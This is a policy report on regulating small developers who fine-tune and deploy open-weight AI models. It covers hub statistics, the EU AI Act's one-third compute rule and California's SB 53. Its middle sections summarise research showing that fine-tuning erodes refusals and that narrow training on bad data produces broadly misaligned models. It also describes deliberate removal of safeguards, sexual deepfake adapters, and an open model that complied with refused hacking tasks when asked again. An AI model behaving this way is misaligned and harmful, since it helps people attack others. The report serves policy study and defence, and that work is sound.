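# Governing small developers who fine-tune and deploy open-weight AI models

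## Who modifies and deploys open-weight models, and how many are they?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and many smaller organisations publish such models, which produce text, code, images, speech or video. Individuals, university groups and firms modify these models and use the results.

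Laws on advanced AI mostly address the few companies that train the most powerful models. Most of the people who modify those models lack the lawyers and safety staff that these companies employ. Governments have to decide which duties, if any, these people should have, and who else might carry those duties instead. The closest precedent is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied one demanding set of rules to a great many small organisations since 2018. It helps to know first what modifying a model involves, who does it, and how many of them there are.

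### What a release makes possible

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer combines with an input to calculate an output. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights over huge amounts of data until the outputs are good. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, customers send it requests and receive answers, and the company can monitor or refuse requests and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can run the model without contacting the company, and the company cannot recall the copies.

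A model can be open-weight without being open source. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. So a person who builds on one of these models usually has the finished weights but only a vague idea of what went into them. The models are still powerful, and the leading ones reach the scores of the best closed models two to five months later, according to *Hugging Face报告*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that summarises figures from Hugging Face. Hugging Face runs the largest model hub, a website that hosts model weights for download.

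### How people change a model, and what it costs

Full fine-tuning continues training the model on new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used, and can change every weight. An 8-billion-parameter model at the usual two bytes per weight takes up 16 gigabytes of memory. During training, a standard set-up also stores corrections and running averages for each weight, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes. No gaming graphics card has that much memory, so the developer rents data-centre processors by the hour.

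Adapters avoid most of this. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Suppose one layer contains a grid of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer trains two narrow grids, B (4,096 rows, 16 columns) and A (16 rows, 4,096 columns), and the modified layer uses W + BA. Together, A and B hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W. Only A and B need the extra training memory, so a developer can train an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on one good gaming card. The finished file is a small fraction of the model's size.

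Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. It needs no training and can be done on an ordinary computer with enough memory. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At four bits instead of sixteen, an 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4 and runs on a decent laptop, with some loss of quality.

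Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) cite that result in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* as a sign of how cheaply others can improve a model. Still, 1 percent of a $100 million training run is $1 million. Hobbyists can afford fine-tuning because they can use small models and adapters. If a processor rents for a few dollars an hour, training an adapter overnight costs roughly tens of dollars.

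Adapters are also the most common type of derivative, at least for the most popular models. In Hugging Face's table of derivatives, 94,320 of the 134,553 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family are adapters, compared with 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 compressed copies. Adapters account for 37,779 of the 38,823 derivatives of Black Forest Labs' image models. Meta's models, however, have more fine-tunes (21,056) than adapters (13,225).

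### From the upstream developer to the user

The upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released the original model. Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that somebody else developed, including people who leave the weights unchanged and write software around the model, for instance to turn it into an agent that carries out tasks. Hubs that distribute weights and hosts that run models on their servers for others sit between these developers and the eventual user, and each party sees a different part of how a model is modified and used.

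| Actor | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Its own training data and tests; after release, only what others make public | Safeguards trained into the model, licence terms, the decision to release |
| Model hub | Files, account names, requests for downloads | Removal of files, conditions for access |
| Downstream developer | The weights, its own data and tests; little about how the original came to be | The modification, its documentation, who receives it |
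| Host | Potentially every request and answer | Filters, suspension of accounts |
| User | The answers | How to use them; with a local copy, nearly everything |

The last row matters most for governance. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, warns that people can run many open models on their own fairly cheap hardware, where there may be no monitoring. A model hub has roughly the same oversight as an app developer only when it also runs models for its visitors, rather than just distributing files. Still, *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because it is where everyone looks for models.

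The licence is the only formal control that upstream developers keep over their models after release, and people who modify the models sometimes replace it with a less restrictive one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared licences across 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it. The licence had changed in about 15 percent of pairs, mostly towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to pass on its terms. When derivatives of Gemma models carry a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has this requirement. Some of these changes may breach the original terms.

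The chain can also be much longer than the table suggests. Laufer and colleagues traced one IBM language model through 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen of them derived directly from IBM's release. Thirteen of those eighteen were compressed copies, and only two had descendants of their own. Elsewhere on the hub, they found lineages nearly 40 generations deep. Somebody at the end of such a lineage has no dealings with the company that released the original model, and may not know which company it was.

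### The small developers

A small developer is a downstream developer with few staff, little or no revenue and no compliance department. Many are individuals. A hobbyist might make an adapter for a favourite drawing style, or shrink a chatbot to run on an old computer, and give the result away. Academics modify models to study them or to serve a field or language that companies neglect. Some also do basic engineering for other users. In late October 2026, a compressed copy of a new DeepSeek model, made by a research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, was listed with 1.38 million downloads on Hugging Face's *Models* page, compared with 117,000 for DeepSeek's own version.

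Start-ups modify models to sell the result. Other small firms adapt models for use in their own business, which makes them both developers and deployers, though they often don't think of themselves as developers.

Malicious actors also modify models to make them more dangerous, but they are hard to identify from a list of files. Several popular entries on the same October page were labeled "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. One of these, an image model, showed 2.18 million downloads. The label does not indicate why the maker modified the model or what the people downloading it wanted.

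Two invented cases will make the later legal questions concrete. In the first, a four-person firm that advises tenants downloads an 8-billion-parameter language model and fine-tunes it on several thousand past questions and answers, some of which contain tenants' names and addresses. The firm runs the modified model on a rented server as a chatbot for its website, where it tells people whether their landlord may raise the rent or keep a deposit. The firm never publishes the modified weights.

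The second case is a hobbyist who trains an adapter for an image model on her gaming computer at home, using forty pictures in a style she likes. She uploads it to a hub under a pseudonym, with a three-line description, and earns nothing from it. Strangers download it and combine it with adapters she has never heard of.

### How many models, and how many people

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* counted about 300,000 models on Hugging Face in August 2023. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues cited more than 900,000. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and July 2026. That is about 2,500 new models a day. By late October 2026, Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models.

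These totals mix original models with derivatives. To separate them, Laufer and colleagues collected the descriptive data of all 1.86 million models then on the hub, along with their model cards, which describe each model's origin and uses. Developers can tag an upload with the model it came from and the method they used, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. Because developers don't always fill in the tags, some fine-tunes look like original models.

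The number of derivatives is uncertain even for a well-studied model family such as Qwen. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 counting every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day. That same month, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. A regulator who wanted a register of modified models would first have to define what counts as one.

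Very few of these models get much use. The best evidence is from Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, who had access to Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which together accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads. A much smaller group of 2,875 models, those that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, took 49.6 percent. (Hugging Face's March report attributes that share to the top 200 models, apparently by mistake.)

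Downloads were even more concentrated in Hugging Face's report of August 2026, where 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. Taken together, the two sets of figures would mean that the number of models with more than 200 downloads halved in a year, so they almost certainly use different counting methods. Both still show that a small share of models receives most of the downloads. On the August figures, about 44,000 repositories receive nearly all of them. Those repositories belong to at most 44,000 developers, including large companies. A regulator could conceivably deal with that many, but the other 2.9 million models would be much harder to cover.

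Longpre and colleagues also tracked whose models people download, and found that small developers' share has increased. They counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, to exclude old models that automated software downloads repeatedly. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together held 40 to 60 percent of downloads. The share of developers outside the top 20 has since grown from about 20 percent to more than half. Among the most popular models, companies' share fell from around 70 percent to 37 percent, while that of unaffiliated users rose from 17 to 39 percent. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen became popular. Much of the new activity is repackaging, as three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats had over 22 percent of downloads in the latest year.

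None of these figures is a count of people, and the plausible range for the number of developers is very wide. Hugging Face reported 13 million users in 2025, but many of them may never have uploaded anything. Williams and colleagues guessed that downstream developers number "in the thousands", which looks low beside three million models, though one account can publish hundreds.

### What the figures leave out

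Download counts are a weaker measure of how many people use a model than they appear. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the hub counts requests for certain files, and that these may come from unattended automated processes. Some requests now come from AI coding agents, which Hugging Face lists as users in their own right. Download counts can also understate use, since a company can run a model on a thousand machines after downloading it once.

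Re-uploads inflate the number of models, because the same weights can appear under many names. Pseudonyms make developers hard to count, since one person may run several accounts and a group may share one. They also hide where developers are. In Longpre and colleagues' data for the year to August 2025, 34 percent of downloads went to models from unaffiliated users and another 24 percent to models from international or online groups. More than half of downloads therefore went to models with no country attached, which complicates the use of national laws.

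The largest gap in the hub's statistics is private work. When a firm fine-tunes a model and keeps the result on its own server, or someone runs a model at home, the hub records only the original download. The statistics count the hobbyist's adapter as one of three million models, probably with fewer than 200 downloads, but they omit the tenancy firm's model even if thousands of people rely on its advice.

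## What risk can a small developer's changes add?

Upstream developers usually train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Someone who modifies the weights can weaken that training, by accident or on purpose, and can also make the model better at something dangerous.

Accidents happen for two reasons, which call for different rules. Some developers don't know that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. The tenancy firm from the previous section may be one of them, and a clear warning on the model's download page might be enough to change what it does. Other developers know about the problem but lack the staff, money or tests to check their own model. They need free tools or somebody else to do the testing, rather than another warning. A developer who intends harm will ignore guidance and can lie on a compliance form, so the remaining options are penalties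 and whatever control the hosts and distributors have.

### How harmless training weakens safeguards

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's small Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular public datasets of ordinary questions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on a dataset called Alpaca raised the share of answers with the highest score from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share rose in every combination of model and dataset they tried, by 11.5 to 26.3 percentage points. Training in larger steps on smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety further, and a beginner could easily choose such settings.

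Those models are now old, but newer ones have shown the same effect. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained adapters for two small open models on compressed weights, which is roughly how a hobbyist would work. They saved 150 versions during training and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled.

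To find out why fine-tuning made the models less safe, they had one of the models answer the training questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The amount of training and the tools were the same, but the model lost far less of its safety. So the main cause seems to be the new material rather than the process of fine-tuning. This is a problem for small developers, who fine-tune because they have material that the original model lacks.

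Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of the loss. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because they tested models and did not ask developers.

Experiments like these use datasets that researchers picked, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had modified and uploaded to Hugging Face. Seven such models related to a small Llama model scored about 3.1 points lower on safety, on average, than Meta's own chat version. The average drop is 4.9 points if it includes an eighth model, Meta's raw model from before its chat and safety training, which nobody downstream had modified. The seven modified models range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2, and they include at least one whose maker had deliberately weakened its refusals.

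A group of modified Qwen models lost no safety on average. Their main problem was that they refused more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages can't be extended to the whole hub. Still, the typical loss in their sample is much smaller than the laboratory results suggest.

How much a loss matters also depends on what the model is for. Tenants who ask the firm's chatbot about a deposit are unlikely to ask it how to commit fraud. If they did, the answer would probably add little to what they could find elsewhere. The loss matters more in a chatbot for teenagers, because some of them may ask about self-harm. A hobbyist who uploads a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know who will use it.

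### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make money quickly. A model trained on secure code did not do this.

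The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting results, but 6 percent on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

Insecure code is unusual training data. Bad advice is more common, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on it has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct ones did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

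A small firm's data could easily contain subtle errors. The tenancy firm's old answers, for example, may cite rent rules that have since changed. But in these experiments every answer was wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. Data written by real people produced broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or that had become slightly incoherent. A few outdated answers among several thousand good ones are therefore unlikely to make the firm's chatbot malicious, and much more likely to make it give wrong answers about rent.

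Researchers disagree about how often open models show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve of them on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of their training runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters, far too many for a gaming computer. The effect tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

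Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found the effect in much smaller models. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If a model behaves badly in a share r of its answers before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

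(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that goes from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5 because it has moved halfway from its starting point to the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Copies trained on the same questions with good answers scored close to zero.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a jump at 200 billion. Insecure code made up a minority of their datasets, and it had little effect on their models when they asked the original eight questions. Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger, at least in small models. The results at both extremes of their list are also doubtful. Ministral became less competent in general, which can look like misbehaviour, and the adapter may have had little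 influence on Qwen3.8-27B because of how that model is built.

There is also some doubt about what these tests measure. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless data about aesthetic preferences and counted 5.9 percent of the coherent answers as misaligned. Training on crude toilet humour gave 4.5 percent. Others have reported similar rates for malicious data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle because whether it appears depends on seemingly minor features of the training data.

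Emergent misalignment is a real possibility for a small developer, but ordinary work is unlikely to cause it. The loss of refusals that Qi and Fraser measured is better established and can happen without any bad data.

### Developers who cannot test

A developer who knows these risks will want to test the modified model. Running a test is fairly cheap, but interpreting the result is harder. Fraser and colleagues used 440 requests and graded the answers with a free model, and a rented processor can get through that many requests in well under an hour.

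Fraser and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one version fulfilled 73 percent of the unsafe requests and another 82 percent. That nine-point difference is larger than the average loss in Han and Takahashi's Llama group. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer who tests one model once could easily miss a typical loss or see one that isn't there. Even repeated tests of a single model gave different results.

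Standard tests also leave out most of what a small firm needs to know, such as whether a chatbot gives the right notice period for a rent increase. The tenancy firm is better placed to check that than any laboratory, because it could keep a few hundred of its old questions out of the training data and compare the chatbot's answers with the firm's own.

Several repairs are cheap enough for small developers. Qi and colleagues added a few hundred examples of refusals to the Alpaca data, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 to about 20 percent, still well above the original model's 5.5 percent. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with about 200 good examples. Han and Takahashi used the original chat model to make a small add-on file that other people can attach to models derived from it without any training. The file raised the Llama group's safety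 score by about 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. On Qwen models, it increased needless refusals and reduced general ability more than it did on Llama models.

Upstream developers can also supply a separate filter that checks requests and answers. A small firm's fine-tuning can't damage this filter, so the firm keeps the safeguard as long as it leaves the filter on. Anyone can switch it off, but *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still counts such filters as useful against accidental harm.

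### Developers who intend harm

People can also remove a model's safeguards on purpose, quickly and cheaply. A later section covers whether upstream developers can train models to resist this.

The best-documented harmful modifications are adapters that make an image model produce pictures of a particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub for image models, and found almost 35,000 of these, nearly all on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of about 2,000 adapters studied more closely, 96 percent depicted women. The names, tags and descriptions of many indicated that they were for sexual images, although the hubs' terms forbid this.

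Making an adapter that depicts a real person takes as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. The technique is the same one the hobbyist uses to make an adapter for a drawing style. The two files may have the same size and the same parent model, and no threshold for computing power or number of users would separate them. A regulator would have to look at what the adapter depicts and whether the person agreed to it.

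Hawkins and colleagues counted models rather than images or victims, and a single download can lead to thousands of images or to none. For ethical reasons, they generated no images themselves and relied on the tags and descriptions that uploaders had written. They also could not see adapters that people make and share in private, so the true number is probably higher.

### More capable models

Modifications can increase risk by adding abilities as well as by removing safeguards. Davidson and colleagues measured such improvements as a "compute-equivalent gain". If an improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is five. According to Williams and colleagues' summary of the results, most of the techniques studied gave a gain of more than five on the relevant benchmarks, and many gave more than 20. The techniques included fine-tuning,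 teaching a model to use tools such as a web browser, and having it produce several answers and choose the best.

Each of these gains applies to particular tasks, and gains from different techniques don't simply multiply, so the figures don't mean that a hobbyist can turn any small model into a leading one. Upstream developers have also adopted many of these techniques since 2023, so someone who downloads a model today gets much of the benefit before changing anything.

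Unmodified open models are already a concern in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The institute gave them 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that these models could break into a well-protected company.

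Safeguards did little to hinder these tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. A later British and American evaluation of Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 found that it was better at attacks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks without refusing. An attacker using one of these models has little need for a downstream developer to remove its refusals.

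Attackers may still want models that are better at a particular job. In a forecast to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered it almost certain that most threat groups outside the top tier would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. It added that capable open models probably make it easier for both attackers and defenders to build specialised tools.

### Compared with what?

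*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. By that standard, a list of harmful things an open model can do proves little. Removing a model's refusals adds very little risk if the information it then gives is already in standard textbooks.

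Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) argues that whether an answer does harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A supplier and a fraudster, for example, could send an accounts clerk the same email asking for payment of an attached invoice. The essay concludes that the main defences against misuse, such as email filters, belong outside the model.

Closed models carry risks too. Half of Qi's experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute, concluded that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models may push people towards informal channels and foreign providers where nobody can monitor them.

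A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can inspect their data and test the resulting model. It also keeps control over the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. The marginal risk of open models changes as they improve. If they reach a dangerous level of hacking ability a few months after closed models do, they add risk by making that ability available without monitoring. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and that gap has become shorter.

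For rules on small developers, it is more useful to compare a modified model with the open model it came from than to ask whether companies should release weights at all, the focus of much of this debate. Modification often adds little hacking risk, since the best open models already help attackers. Accidental loss of safeguards adds some risk, but how much depends on who uses the model and what for. The deepfake adapters add the most. An image model's training data usually includes no pictures of a woman with a few thousand followers online, so the model cannot depict her until somebody trains it to. People could make fake nudes in Photoshop long before adapters existed, but each picture took skill and time, and now a stranger can make as many as he likes.

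Evidence that modified models have caused harm is harder to find than evidence that they can. Williams and colleagues, who favour some regulation, concede that verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this is because it is difficult to trace a harm to a particular modification, and because journalists tend to report the misuse without asking about the model. They cite news reports of sexual deepfakes but did not know whether modified models had produced them. Hawkins and colleagues have since shown that there are many models modified to make sexual deepfakes and that people download them, but did not establish which model produced which image.

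The scarcity of documented harm is only weak evidence that modifications are safe, because a picture does not usually reveal which weights produced it, and a private chatbot that gives bad advice leaves no public record. Still, the scarcity makes it hard to justify heavy duties for everyone who uploads a model. The case for acting is strongest against sexual deepfake adapters, because the modification itself makes the harm possible and the uploader has often stated the adapter's purpose in the description.

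## Where do laws on frontier models stop?

Most laws on the most powerful models decide which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Some also consider the developer's revenue or spending. Hardly any small developers come near these thresholds on their own. It is harder to decide whether a law applies when a small developer modifies a model that someone else trained with enormous amounts of compute.

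### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and places it on the market under their own name. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

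The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

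When a developer cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. Models in these two categories have normally used at least 10²⁵ and 10²³ operations respectively, so the fallback is usually stricter than a third of the real figure.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it has committed to following its interpretation in the guidelines.

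### The tenancy firm's chatbot

A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or part of a word:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the upstream developer trained the tenancy firm's 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The firm then fine-tunes it on 5,000 old exchanges of about 1,000 tokens each, going through them ten times, for a total of about 50 million tokens.

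| For an 8-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of the original | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fallback if the original figure is unknown | about 700 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The firm's fine-tuning | 50 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The firm's training uses 100,000 times less computation than the threshold. On a rented processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the training takes less than two hours and costs about $5. Reaching the threshold would take about 167,000 processor-hours and cost about $500,000.

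Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the rule compares only amounts of text, and the firm would need 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The Commission chose a relative test partly so that people who modify small models would not face a stricter rule than people who modify large ones. Adapters take somewhat less compute per token than full fine-tuning, because training doesn't compute corrections for the frozen weights. Simple merging involves no training, so it can never reach the threshold.

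The firm is exempt because it used little compute. Keeping the weights private would not exempt it, because the Commission counts a model as placed on the market when somebody first offers it in the EU through a chatbot on a website.

If the firm did cross the threshold, its duties would cover only the modification. It would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for its new training data (its old correspondence with tenants) and publish a summary of that data. A developer who releases the modified weights free of charge under an open-source licence can skip the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary. These limits do not apply to the most powerful models, those with systemic risk. Anyone who significantly changes one must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models.

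The European Commission expects few people to be in either position at present. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### Who answers for smaller changes?

The guidelines are less clear about who must update the model's documentation when a change stays below the threshold. Orrick, a law firm, interprets them in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) as implicitly leaving this to the original provider, even though modifiers have no duty to tell that provider anything. Orrick advises providers to use contracts that require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and cover any resulting fines.

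That may work between two companies, but a hobbyist who downloads weights from a hub does not negotiate a contract. An upstream developer who wrote such clauses into a public licence could lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

Orrick also points to a possible exception, based on the Blue Guide (the Commission's handbook on product law), under which someone who markets a modified model under their own name might become its provider. Taken literally, this would include a large share of the derivatives on Hugging Face, since uploaders publish them from their own accounts. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's expectation that few modifiers will qualify as providers.

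Repeated changes raise a similar problem. The guidelines leave open whether several small modifications by the same developer add up, and Orrick recommends keeping a running total. One firm can do that for its own changes, but nobody can do it for a model that dozens of unconnected developers have modified in turn.

### Cheap changes with large effects

The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It wanted a test that the many developers who have to check their own position could apply, and it chose compute because it is fairly easy to estimate. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who write as compliance professionals, doubt that compute is easy to estimate, because modifiers often lack the upstream developer's figures. Their more serious objection is that some changes need little compute but greatly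 alter a model's behaviour or risks.

The experiments on fine-tuning support them. Training on the small Alpaca dataset was enough to weaken the refusals of two chat models. The deepfake adapters are even further below the compute threshold. A home graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second does 9 × 10¹⁶ in 15 minutes, which is less than 1/300,000 of even the lowest fallback threshold.

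Davidson and colleagues found that gains in ability can also take little compute. If compute stands for capability, as the guidelines assume, a technique worth a fivefold increase in compute amounts to a change much larger than the one-third threshold. The rule does not count this gain because it measures only the compute the modifier used.

In principle, the Commission could still treat a modification below the one-third threshold as significant, because the threshold is only indicative. But the FAQ presents it as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so a small developer reading it will reasonably conclude that a modification below a third won't make them one. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an academic study of these provisions, lists fine-tuning along the value chain as a possible loophole.

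For ordinary models, the loophole probably does little harm. The tenancy firm escapes duties on documentation and copyright, which would neither restore a chatbot's refusals nor stop anyone from making a deepfake adapter. The loophole matters more for models with systemic risk, because the missing duties then include testing for dangerous abilities and reducing risks. The Commission justifies its line partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. That implies that providers should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the cheap removal of safeguards.

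### Judging a change by its consequences

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether a modification creates new risks or worsens existing ones. They borrow failure mode and effects analysis from engineering. Engineers list the ways a product could fail, then rank each failure by how severe it is, how often it is likely to happen and how easy it is to detect.

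The tenancy firm could use this method. Its chatbot might quote a rent rule that has since changed. This is fairly likely and could cost a tenant money, and the tenant would probably not notice. The chatbot might also repeat a name or address from the training data, which is perhaps less likely but harder to correct. The one-third rule gives the firm no reason to consider either risk.

Hacker and Holweg would have the upstream developer test the original model on standard benchmarks and the modifier test the changed version in the setting where people will use it. A modifier who keeps a copy of the original, which is easy with open weights, can run a harmful request through both versions to see whether the modification caused the problem. Hacker and Holweg also want a database of models and modifications, and simpler ways for small firms to comply without reducing their liability.

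Their test would catch risks that a compute threshold misses, but it would be harder to apply, because two careful people may disagree about whether a risk has grown, while a developer can calculate compute in a minute. According to Endal and colleagues' summary, Hacker and Holweg count fine-tuning and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) among the changes that can be substantial, and they generally exempt new prompts and document search. If most fine-tuning qualified as substantial, tens of thousands of people on Hugging Face would have to work out whether they were providers, though those who make sexual deepfakes would presumably ignore the requirement.

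Dividing the testing seems more useful than the legal test. The tenancy firm could test its own chatbot without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model.

### California's two thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

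Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an open-weight model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The firm's version is therefore plausibly a frontier model, however little compute the firm added.

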